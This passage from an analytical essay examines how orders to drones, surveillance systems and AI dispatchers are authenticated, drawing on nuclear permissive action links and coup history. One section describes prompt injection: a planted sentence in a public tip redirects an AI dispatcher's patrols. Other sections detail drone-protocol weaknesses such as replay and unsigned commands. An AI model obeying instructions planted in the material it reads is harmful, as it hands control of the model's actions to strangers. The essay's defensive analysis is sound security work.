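Designers can soften the trade-off by giving permissions for different actions different lifetimes. Permission to fire might last an hour, and permission to film a week. Letting the power to order drones back to base last for years would be risky, because a plotter could use it to send away the drones guarding a palace. Drones that land when their credentials expire would also leave the palace unguarded.

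### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system that combines most of these rules, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry lists each AI system with the person or organisation responsible for it, and a component called the "legal interlock" checks each act against the AI's instructions before it happens. For a military drone, those instructions would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan.

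Credentials narrow at each step down the chain of command, as the major's did. The same rule covers machines that command other machines, so a lead drone could give the rest of its swarm no more authority than it has itself. Commanders would also fix the area, the period and the classes of target before launch, and the drone's authority would lapse at those limits whether or not anyone could reach it. (A drone that finds its position by satellite can be wrong about its area if somebody transmits a false signal.)

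The paper works through a fictional exercise with a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where the planners expect the radio link to drop. A chip inside the aircraft checks four clauses of the mission plan and blocks any manoeuvre outside them. The command system checks two more once the link returns. If command revokes the mission while the link is down, the drone receives the revocation only when contact is restored, and until then only the plan's own limits restrain it.

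If an enemy captures a drone, command revokes its credential and every credential derived from it, and other machines reject the drone once they receive the revocation. The chip that holds the credential is supposed to prevent the captor from copying it into another machine. These measures protect the rest of the force fairly well but do less about the captured drone, which may keep its authority until it reaches one of its limits.

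AULA is still a proposal and, as its paper acknowledges, has no published formal specification, proof that authority can never grow along a chain, or threat model (a statement of the attacks a design must withstand). Simulations are under way, but the results are still to come, and a second paper is meant to cover lethal weapons. The design does not stop an officer from approving a plan without reading it, though doing so leaves a record.

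The gap in the threat model that matters most for a coup is a malicious operator of the "control plane", which Blycha and colleagues list among the dangers the model still has to cover. The control plane holds the live status of every credential and sends out revocations, so in a single-party state the ruler would want to run it, and a faction would want to take it from him. The design also calls for a registry that is independent of everyone who deploys AI and whose operator owes duties to a court or regulator. It is hard to see who could run such a registry in a state where no court can overrule the party.

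### Radio links to drones

Many drones check far less than this. PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, take commands through a messaging format called MAVLink. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) explains that an operator can use MAVLink to set missions, move a drone's home position or redraw its geofence, the boundary that is supposed to contain it.

The first version of MAVLink has no authentication. Anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can inject commands, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). Version 2 added optional signing, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes. The sender runs a 32-byte secret key, the message and a timestamp through a hash function, which condenses any input to a fixed length, and sends the first 48 bits of the output as the signature. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and checks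 that the signatures match. An intruder trying a thousand signatures a second would need almost 9,000 years to try all of the about 281 trillion possibilities.

The main weakness of MAVLink signing is that both ends hold the same key, so any machine that can check an order can also forge one. A plotter who took apart a MAVLink drone would find the secret key that commands every drone sharing it, whereas the ruler's drones in the earlier example contain only public keys. The specification allows a separate key for each connection, which would limit the damage to one machine. But the signature can't be used to give a major fewer powers than a general, because anyone who has the key can give any order.

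To stop replays, a receiver requires timestamps to increase and discards any signed message more than a minute behind its own clock. This works less well after a restart because PX4 saves its latest timestamp only when it shuts down properly, and most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that the stored time then usually falls back to when somebody last installed a key. An attacker who has recorded a genuine order since then may be able to replay it.

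Signing is off by default in the PX4 autopilot, and switching it on does nothing until the owner has loaded a key over a USB cable. The key is stored on a memory card, and removing the card turns signing off. For safety, the autopilot accepts unsigned collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft even with signing on, so a stranger can still send it false ones.

In March 2026 the US vulnerability database listed the lack of default message signing as a flaw, and the government's industrial security team rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), if a drone doesn't use signing, anyone who can reach its interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on its computer.

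Purpose-built military drones use other links, which are mostly secret and presumably much more secure. But cheap armed drones often start from open-source parts, and Ukrainian forces have flown attack drones on ArduPilot. A government that quickly builds a large force from such parts could easily leave signing off, especially if signing makes the drones harder to repair or share between units. Signatures don't help against jamming, because a drone has to receive an order before it can check it.

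### Accounts and logs in surveillance systems

An officer who works on a camera network logs in once at the start of her shift, perhaps with a password and a code from her phone, instead of signing each search. The server then gives her browser a session token, a long random number that the browser sends back with every click. Until the session ends, anyone who copies the token or sits down at her unlocked computer can search, track and dispatch in her name.

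Revoking access is much easier than with drones, though, because the server that holds the accounts also checks them. Once an administrator closes an account, the server rejects that user's next request. The 12-hour dilemma doesn't arise unless somebody cuts off the server. The administrator has a great deal of power, because the same person can usually also open accounts, reset passwords and change what each account may do. A faction that wants to follow the ruler's car may find it easier to recruit an administrator than to steal a general's password.

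These platforms also keep access logs, which record the account, the time and the search. A log correctly identifies who ran a search only if the account's owner was the one using it. In January 2025 a federal drug agent used the login of a police detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, to run immigration searches on a network of licence-plate cameras, and the log recorded them under the detective's account.

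An administrator might also delete embarrassing log entries. The usual defence is to put a hash of each entry into the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks every link after it. AULA's registry uses this method, and anyone who kept an earlier signed copy of the chain's end point can detect a change. But Blycha and colleagues concede that outside tests can't show whether a registry publishes every record it holds. A log also helps mostly after the event, and if a coup succeeds, its leaders will control the log and could use it to identify the officers who tried to find them.

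### Agents that take orders in ordinary language

Suppose a police commander sends a signed instruction to an AI dispatcher, a language model that can command patrols: "Read tonight's reports and send patrols where they are needed." One of the reports is a tip from the public in which somebody has written that the commander now wants every patrol at the airport. The model receives the instruction and the reports as a single text, so it may well follow the planted sentence. This attack is known as prompt injection.

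The commander's signature is genuine. The dispatcher has its own valid credential, so the patrols' checks will pass as well. The order still comes from a stranger, and no check in the chain can detect this, because nobody forged a signature or stole a key.

Requiring everyone to sign their reports would help less than it seems to, because a signature shows who sent a report but doesn't turn a sentence inside it into an order. Marking a source as trusted can even make a model more vulnerable to planted instructions. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kereopa-Yorke and others in which software presented every source in its registry to a model as authoritative. The model was more exposed to planted instructions than when it retrieved the same kind of material without that software. Adding an integrity check and one more required field in the model's response removed the difference in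 the affected cases.

It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to limit what its credential can do. The dispatcher might be allowed to move ten patrols an hour and need a person's approval for anything bigger. A separate program that the text in the reports can't influence would enforce the limit. In AULA, an interlock asks for approval by sending a person an exact description of the proposed act, and it carries out only what that person approved.

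Orders in ordinary language raise a second difficulty, even when every order is genuine. "Secure the square" might mean closing two streets or arresting 500 people. A signature guarantees that nobody changed the words, but the machine acts on an interpretation of them. Command software of the kind the Pentagon is developing turns a commander's sentence into detailed orders that he never wrote. If he signs only his sentence, the software determines what it means. Requiring him to sign the detailed orders may leave him with 200 to read before the drones can act, and he will probably start approving them unread.

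### What the signer knew

A valid signature doesn't show that the signer acted freely or with sound judgment. A ruler might sign with a gun to his head, or while drunk, feverish or badly misinformed. A faction that controls his briefings may not need his key if it can persuade him that a loyal regiment has mutinied, so that he signs the order to attack it himself.

A person who signs an order may not have seen what it really says. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page that staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. The staff saw a routine transfer and approved it with their keys, but the message they signed gave the thieves control of a wallet, from which they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea. Every signature was genuine, and requiring several people to sign didn't help because they all relied on the same false page.

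The best defence is a small separate device that displays the order on its own screen and signs only what it displays. This should work for an order with six short fields, but it works much less well for a 40-page mission plan or a software update, because no ruler will read either one on such a small screen.

### If the mathematics fails

All these checks assume that nobody can work out a secret key from the public one. In the small RSA example, anyone who can factor 33 could do so. If that assumption fails, a plotter can forge the ruler's orders without bribing or threatening anybody. He only needs to take the ruler's public key from any drone, work out the secret key and sign his own orders with it, and the logs will record them as the ruler's.

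On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so better programming can't remove them. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to newer algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

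The statement doesn't name the weak algorithms. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive US systems to speed up the same switch. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Many modern signature schemes use elliptic curves, whose short keys and signatures suit small devices. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys, so its list would look the same with or without a new attack. The joint statement has since confirmed a real discovery, but it doesn't settle whether Valsorda is right about the curves. MAVLink's crude signatures might well survive, because they depend on a hash function rather than public-key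 mathematics.

The replacements are the "post-quantum" standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. The main standard for signatures is ML-DSA. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight large technology companies backed a faster move to these standards, says the new weaknesses don't affect them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order this year moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

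The new standards may not last either. ML-DSA is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and around the start of December Anthropic published quantum algorithms for some lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these algorithms gain their advantage only on lattices far larger than the standards use, so they don't break ML-DSA, though cryptographers should reassess its strength. Otto reports that Anthropic told the public it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, before anyone had put it into production. It therefore makes sense to adopt the new standards now and build machines that can change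 schemes later.

The switch makes orders to drones take longer to send by radio. An elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, and one from the version of ML-DSA that the NSA requires is 4,627. The major's order travels with three signatures and two public keys, which total 256 bytes with the old scheme and about 19,000 with the new one. At 19.2 kilobits a second, the slowest of the common MAVLink radio speeds, sending them takes eight seconds instead of a tenth of a second. Drones that store the credentials before take-off need only the last signature, which takes about two seconds to send.

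A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken, whereas a forger can only attack machines that still accept the old signatures. Engineers therefore tended to upgrade encryption first, but Valsorda now considers signatures urgent too. The upgrade usually arrives as a signed software update, which a drone that knows only the old scheme will check with that scheme. Anyone who can break it can send the drones a fake upgrade that installs his own key as the root. The owner has to finish the switch before that becomes possible, and the drones have to stop accepting the old signatures altogether. A machine that requires both kinds of signature is safe as long as one scheme holds, but if it accepts either, a forger only has to break the weaker one.

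Some machines can't switch at all. The surest way to stop plotters from swapping the root key is to burn it permanently into the drone's chip, together with the program that checks it, but then the owner can't replace either one. The NSA advises operators to identify the equipment they can't patch, and Hurst points out that military command systems may have to run for decades.

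## What nuclear locks do, and how far the comparison holds

For more than sixty years, governments have tried to build nuclear weapons that are useless to anyone without permission to fire them. The best-known result is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside the weapon that keeps it unusable until someone enters the right code. A similar lock would probably disappoint a ruler who wanted an army of drones that nobody could turn against him. A PAL does a narrower job than its reputation suggests, and it does that job well partly because of the characteristics of bombs.

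### Why the United States locked its bombs

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet tank invasion of Western Europe but could not, for political reasons, keep a large enough army there to stop it. It relied on nuclear weapons and shared many of them with NATO members, as Bellovin explained in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). By law only the president could order their use, but some of the bombs were carried by foreign planes with foreign pilots.

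In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a base in West Germany with members of a congressional committee. In *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Burr (2014) retells what Agnew remembered decades later. German fighter-bombers were armed with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot the bombs.

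Agnew went home and proposed an electronic lock. He and Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, built a rough model and convinced the committee with a demonstration. In an interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew admitted that the model didn't work. The green light came on when the red one should have, so he waited to see which light came on and then explained what it meant.

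On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order was the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM-160. Attached to it was a memo in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop a single deranged person
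- meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control its weapons
- prevent American or allied forces from using them without permission in a crisis or a battle
- keep them useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them by force

Wiesner thought the available equipment would give substantial protection against deranged individuals and disobedient units. It could not protect against seizure by force, because nobody had yet developed a way for a weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The full programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

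Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, concludes that NSAM-160, the order to install PALs, arose from fears about the countries where the bombs were stationed, and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons. Many people assume that Washington built PALs to stop an American officer from starting a war on his own. That worry did exist. General Thomas Power ran Strategic Air Command (SAC), which had the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, and one of his own generals later said he used to worry that Power was not stable. But NSAM-160 covered only weapons for NATO, which left out most of the force that Power commanded. The United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that more than a year later, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for the main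 American missile.

The fear about host countries was reasonable. The United States National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the White House gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963. But some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, when the two countries nearly went to war over Cyprus. Bellovin's 2004 account mentions an apparent standoff in 1974 between the army and air force of one of those countries over American nuclear weapons. So the people who might have seized the bombs included rival services of the same government, which is much closer to a struggle between factions than to a foreign invasion.

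The American military strongly opposed the locks. Many senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and they took his order as a sign that he didn't trust them. When they asked Agnew what would happen if the code never arrived, he replied that they were not supposed to go without it, and that waiting for a code was no different from waiting for somebody to say "go". One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, liked the locks because they let him spread his forces out, instead of keeping his weapons together under guard, without worrying that somebody would use the bombs. Other generals eventually accepted this argument, and it would also appeal to a ruler with armed drones, who could station them in twenty towns without having to trust twenty garrison commanders.

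### How the lock works

The details of PALs are secret, and much of what outsiders know comes from testimony, a few declassified memos and educated guesses. The code lengths, however, are fairly well established.

| Type of lock | Code | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Early mechanical locks | 3 digits, later 4 | A combination lock, for example over the socket for an arming plug |
| Categories A and B | 4 digits | An electrically driven switch; with B, a pilot can enter the code from the cockpit |
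| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes that do different things |
| Category F | 12 digits | Much like D, with a longer code |

New locks replaced old ones slowly. As late as 1981, about half were still mechanical.

These codes are short. A machine making a thousand guesses a second could try every 4-digit code in ten seconds, every 6-digit code in about 17 minutes and every 12-digit code in about 32 years. But the limit on wrong codes makes even a 6-digit code hard to guess. If a weapon allowed ten tries (the real number isn't public), a thief's chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 100,000 with six digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve.

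A thief who had a nuclear bomb would rather bypass the lock than guess the code. One designer said that bypassing a lock should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". The first locks were attached to the weapon's wiring, and a competent electrician might have been able to bypass them. Designers then put the lock deep inside the bomb, where nobody could reach it without taking the bomb apart and reassembling it. In later weapons, a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole device, and breaking through it does damage that only the weapons plant can repair.

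Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass a Category F lock. Agnew was less confident, and said in 2005 that people who had access to a weapon for long enough could get past any such device. If he is right, the lock mainly gives the owner time to get the weapon back. That time is still very useful, because most of the American government would be looking for a stolen nuclear bomb.

Newer PALs also recognise several codes. One transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the others locked. Crews can practise with a training code, which produces a realistic response but unlocks nothing. Another code disables the weapon.

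PALs probably don't use digital signatures of the kind a command key produces, because 12 digits is far too short for any known public-key scheme. Engineers built a prototype that did in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it. PALs may still have a historical connection to public-key cryptography, since a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA said that NSAM-160 led the agency to invent it in the 1960s. Bellovin looked for proof and found nothing conclusive, though he suspects that somebody needed a way to show afterwards who had sent an unlock code.

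### The bomb's lock, the launcher's switch and the president's card

Films tend to merge three separate devices into "the nuclear codes".

| Device | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Inside the bomb or warhead | Keeps the weapon from arming without an unlock code |
| Coded switch | On the bomber or in the missile's launch system | Blocks release or launch until the crew receives a code |
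| Identification card, or "biscuit" | In the president's pocket or his aide's briefcase | Lets a command centre confirm that it is talking to the president |

Coded switches guard against misuse by the people who operate the launcher. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off. After that, the coded switch in the aircraft kept the crew from using the bombs without a further code. American submarines at sea had neither device for decades because foreigners were unlikely to capture them and radio contact was poor. They relied instead on procedures that required much of the crew to take part. The Navy did not finish fitting a coded device to its submarine missiles until 1997.

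The president's card is about identity. In early 1962 Kennedy asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, and how the officers there could be sure the instructions came from him, according to Burr (2025). Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how it works today:

1. The president reads a code from the card to a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, and says what he wants to do.
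2. Officers there turn his decision into a message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons.
3. Missile crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare it with the message.
4. They enter the unlock code and turn their keys at the set time.

The card covers only the first step. The president never handles the unlock codes, and the crews don't have them until the order comes.

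On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Hospital staff removed his clothes, along with his authentication card. Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI recovered the card from a hospital bin, but Burr writes that it turned up in a shoe. The aide carrying the "football", the briefcase that holds the war plans and communications equipment, was still at the hotel. For part of that afternoon, the only person who could order a nuclear strike was in surgery without his card.

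A stranger who picked up the card could not have launched anything. He would have had to reach the command centre on the right line and persuade an officer that he was Ronald Reagan, while television news was reporting that Reagan had been shot. Even then, the officers would have had to supply the unlock codes. A command key that signs orders to drones is far more dangerous to lose, because the drone checks only the signature, not other evidence of who sent the order. A ruler could copy the American arrangement by using his key only to prove his identity and having staff hold the keys that the drones accept, but he would then have to trust the staff.

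Jimmy Carter is said to have sent his card to the dry cleaner's, and Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months without anyone finding out. People can overlook the loss of something they never use, but a police commander who signs orders all day would notice her key was missing by the next shift. In this respect a busy automated force is safer than a nuclear one, at least if the thief takes the key rather than copying it.

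### Always and never

A nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever the rightful commander orders their use, which specialists call positive control. It also wants to prevent anyone from using them without permission, which they call negative control. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between these aims the always/never problem, as Narang (2020) explains. Nearly every measure that helps with one aim hurts the other. If the only copy of the unlock code is in the capital, a rogue colonel can't get it, but one bomb on the capital leaves the country unable to use its weapons.

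To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each headquarters that holds the code has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody there steals or leaks the code. For simplicity, suppose these chances are independent.

| Headquarters with the code | Chance that none survives an attack | Chance of a leak in a year |
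|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 18% |

No row in the table is good on both counts, and the right choice depends on whether a government is more afraid of its enemies or its officers. A country that expects a surprise attack will choose a lower row, while a ruler who expects a coup will want to stay at the top.

Scholars call a nuclear command system assertive if central leaders keep the decision to use the weapons, and delegative if commanders can make it. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes escalation more likely even if neither side has crossed a red line. In 1959 US President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president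 in time. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them was responsible. President Johnson changed those orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. Presidents withdrew the remaining advance permissions over the following decades, as warning systems and communications improved.

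A country that locks its nuclear weapons must still choose how to balance "always" (the weapon works when ordered) against "never" (it doesn't work without an order). Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that any level of command could hold the codes. If necessary, the American custodian beside the bomb could have them, which would leave the weapon as ready as it was without a lock.

### Were the launch codes really eight zeros?

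According to Bruce Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), the Strategic Air Command (SAC) set the locks on all its Minuteman missiles to 00000000. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled that crews following the launch checklist had to check that no other digit had been entered by accident. He thought SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with an authorized one. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

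The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition stated that the eight dials on the enabling panel would normally be set to 00000000, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a code. An officer only had to turn a switch. The March 1978 edition was the first to include a step for entering an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came about because SAC removed the enable code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it in the launch order.

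The two sides may partly be arguing about what counts as a code. The manual describes a "secure code" that became available when the officer turned the switch, so the zeros could have been a dial position and the actual code a signal stored in the equipment. The military's denial would then be literally true, but this would make little difference to who controlled the missiles. Blair's documents make it hard to dispute that, until 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock them.

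It is less clear why SAC changed its mind. Bellovin credits Blair, who had spent years lobbying for the change. According to the official history, SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep during a shift, and it needed something to compensate for having only one officer awake at the controls.

The same thing could easily happen to locks on drones. An officer whose career depends on his drones taking off when the ruler orders it has a strong reason to keep the code on a note in the control room, and the ruler may not find out for fifteen years. To learn whether the locks work, the ruler has to send someone to try to use a drone without the code.

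### A bomb waits, but police work every day

A nuclear weapon sits unused, ideally for its whole life, so its owner can accept a slow and awkward lock. Crews change the Minuteman codes about once a year. This long required a visit to every missile, which could take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. MilitarySpot reports that crews have since sent the new codes from their launch centres. A launch order can be brief because planners and lawyers have worked out the options in advance, and the president mostly picks from a list.

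Police drones constantly need new orders that nobody can write in advance. Suppose 600 drones each need ten orders in a 12-hour shift. If the ruler personally read and approved one every ten seconds, the 6,000 orders would take him almost 17 hours. He could instead send one code each morning that unlocks the drones for the day, but then anyone with an ordinary officer's credential, including a plotter, could command them until evening.

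Nuclear forces have the same difficulty once they have to fight. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes use. After a first limited strike, the danger of an unauthorized launch grows, and no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with tight control of the weapons. The record of PALs seems good, but it comes from weapons that nobody has used. Police drones would be used every working day, which would put them in the position of a nuclear force after its first strike.

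A lock makes more sense for a single rare act. A patrol drone might follow cars and film streets on a major's signature but need a code from the capital before it fires a weapon or enters the district around the palace. The code would stop a major from using the drones' weapons to seize power, but he could still use unarmed drones to find and follow the ministers he wants to arrest.

### A disabled bomb is safe, but a disabled guard is not

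If a thief damages a PAL and the weapon disables itself, the United States loses one bomb out of nearly four thousand. The bomb goes back to the plant, and nobody is in danger in the meantime, so it makes sense to design such a weapon to stop working whenever there is doubt.

Shutting down when something looks wrong is a poor rule for whatever guards the ruler. Plotters who have a few hundred loyal soldiers outside the palace only need to keep his drones on the ground, and a lock that follows this rule gives them a way to do it. If each drone disabled itself after ten wrong codes, anyone with a suitable transmitter could ground all 600 by sending ten wrong codes to each. A thief would at least have to get hold of a bomb before he could disable it this way. Drones that check proper digital signatures don't need a limit on tries, because no one can guess a signature, and their designers should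 leave it out.

The contrast is less sharp for countries with small arsenals. Narang notes that some states can't risk having a force that will "fail impotent" in the worst case, and that their leaders may loosen control as a crisis develops. A ruler who depends on a single drone force for his safety is closer to their position than to that of the United States. But loosening control is sensible only if the danger comes from abroad. A leader can give his generals the codes in a foreign crisis because they share an enemy, but in a coup those generals are suspects.

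How much a shutdown would hurt the ruler depends on what other protection he has. He can accept drones that stop when tampered with if human guards surround the palace and the drones only help them, but not if he has dismissed the guards because he no longer trusted them. A pause in a camera network would also hurt him, though probably more slowly, unless the plotters had timed their move for it.

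### The lock does not restrain whoever has the code

PALs protect against the people who store, guard and carry a weapon, but they don't restrain the president. Knight-Boyle considers the American system strong against accidents and unauthorized launches. But if the president gives an illegal or mistaken order, stopping it depends entirely on whether people in the chain of command are willing to stand up to him.

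Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. In early 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came from President Trump. Knight-Boyle argues that officers would not have had to follow either instruction, and that both men might have been unable to stop a launch even if officers had contacted them.

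Ordinary questions might have worked better. General Robert Kehler, who used to lead America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle what he would have done if a president had called unexpectedly to ask for a strike. He would have said he needed more information and asked why they were having this conversation, rather than refusing. Several other people would have been asking similar questions, and answering them all would have taken time. This check depends entirely on the people between the president and the weapon, and an automated force is designed to need very few of them.

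Automation also reduces the number of custodians a lock must guard against, perhaps to a few dozen technicians for a whole fleet of drones. A lock is still useful against them, but it does not restrain the person who holds the code.

This matters even if the ruler does not hold the code. The American president has a card that identifies him, but officers hold the codes that unlock the weapons. Blair told Burr in 2014 that two members of a Minuteman crew could once have composed a complete and valid launch order for the whole strategic missile force, though this has not been publicly confirmed. If it is true, the system depended on the honesty of two junior officers even though the missiles had good locks.

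### Which features carry over

Missiles and single-use attack drones are the closest match to a nuclear bomb. They spend months in storage, they do one thing once, and the owner loses little if one of them stops working. A warhead lock that needs a code from the capital would be a sensible precaution for these weapons, and designers could also copy the training code and the group codes. The protective skin would be harder to copy. A nuclear thief has to defeat the lock because he can't make another bomb core, but someone who steals a cheap drone can replace its computer for a few hundred dollars, so the skin has to protect the warhead itself.

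| PAL feature | Stored missiles and attack drones | Police drones and robots | Camera networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from above before use | Works well | Only for rare acts, such as firing | Only for rare acts, such as tracking a minister |
| Shutdown after wrong codes | Works if a thief has to handle the weapon | Dangerous over the radio | Dangerous, because it locks out real users |
| Damage when somebody opens it | Protects the warhead, but not the drone | Protects the keys inside | Protects keys stored on the server |
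| Separate codes for separate groups | Works well | Works well | Works well |

Group codes are the feature that suits every kind of automated force. Their main drawback is that reaching several groups in an emergency takes time, though only seconds by radio.

In 1971 the United States offered PALs to the Soviet Union, a single-party state, which wasn't interested. Bellovin reports that it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", with the army, the KGB and a political officer all involved in controlling the weapons. The Soviets may have distrusted American designs. But their method also guarded against an officer who has the code and shouldn't be trusted with it, which a lock can't do. The method needs a lot of people, and a ruler who automates his forces is trying to avoid needing them.

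Pakistan used another substitute, storing its warheads apart from its missiles, as a Pakistani brigadier told Agnew. Agnew disliked this because someone could drive off with a loose warhead in a pickup truck. The risk is much smaller with drones, because their warheads are ordinary explosives that a plotting officer could find elsewhere. A ruler could keep the drones in one depot and their warheads or batteries in another, under commanders who dislike each other. Plotters would then need both commanders to cooperate, but so would the ruler when he needed the drones himself.

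## Control of command systems in three coups

A ruler who stores drones and their warheads in separate depots still has to get orders to both commanders. In August 1991, plotters cut the Soviet president's telephone lines and so cut him off from the world's largest nuclear arsenal without going near a weapon. Plots in French Algeria in 1961 and Turkey in 2016 also depended partly on who could send orders and who would follow them.

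| | Moscow, 1991 | Algiers, 1961 | Turkey, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held authority | President Gorbachev | President de Gaulle | President Erdoğan's government |
| Who held the credentials | Three leaders had terminals, and the General Staff had the launch codes | Officers at the nuclear test site | Plotters at military headquarters, who could use the army's message system |
| Who ran communications | The KGB, whose chairman helped lead the plot | The test site had separate links to Paris and Algiers | Plotters had the message system and briefly state television, but not mobile phones |
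| Whose choices decided the outcome | Commanders who put troops on alert but held back from violence | Soldiers who didn't join the revolt and, at the test site, one general | Commanders who rejected the plotters' orders, and crowds in the streets |

All three plots failed, so we can't infer from them how often plotters win once they control a command system. The cases show that a ruler can keep the formal right to command but lose the channel he needs to use it, and that plotters can hold the devices without being obeyed.

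### Moscow: the three terminals

The Soviet counterpart of the American nuclear "football" was Cheget, a portable terminal in a briefcase that went everywhere with the president. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes the two systems behind it. Senior officials could use the Kavkaz network to talk while deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Kavkaz connected to Kazbek, a larger system that linked everyone involved in commanding the long-range nuclear forces.

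Three people had terminals: President Mikhail Gorbachev, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, which ran the armed forces from day to day. A terminal could not launch anything by itself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book on Russia's arsenal, an order to retaliate went through these steps:

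1. The early-warning system reported a missile attack, which activated the terminals.
2. The president sent a "preliminary command", which connected all the links of the launch system.
3. He sent a launch order to the General Staff's central command post.
4. The command post passed it on to the missile crews, submarines and bombers, with one code to prove it was genuine and others to release the weapons.

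The system would not transmit a launch order without a report of an attack. To strike first, the leaders needed the command post to generate that report by hand, which required orders from both the president and the defence minister. The president therefore could not start a nuclear war alone. There is almost no public information about the system, according to the chapter, which bases this account on a handful of open sources.

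### Moscow: from the cut line to the erased terminal

The plotters wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have given the Soviet republics more power. Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov led them, with Vice-President Gennady Yanaev as their figurehead. Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Three officers looked after his terminal in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. The officers took orders only from him, but the KGB guarded the gate and ran the telephone lines.

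Tsypkin translates the evidence that prosecutors later collected from these officers and their commander in Moscow.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 August, 4.32 p.m. | Every line to the officers' room goes dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which blames "a breakdown" |
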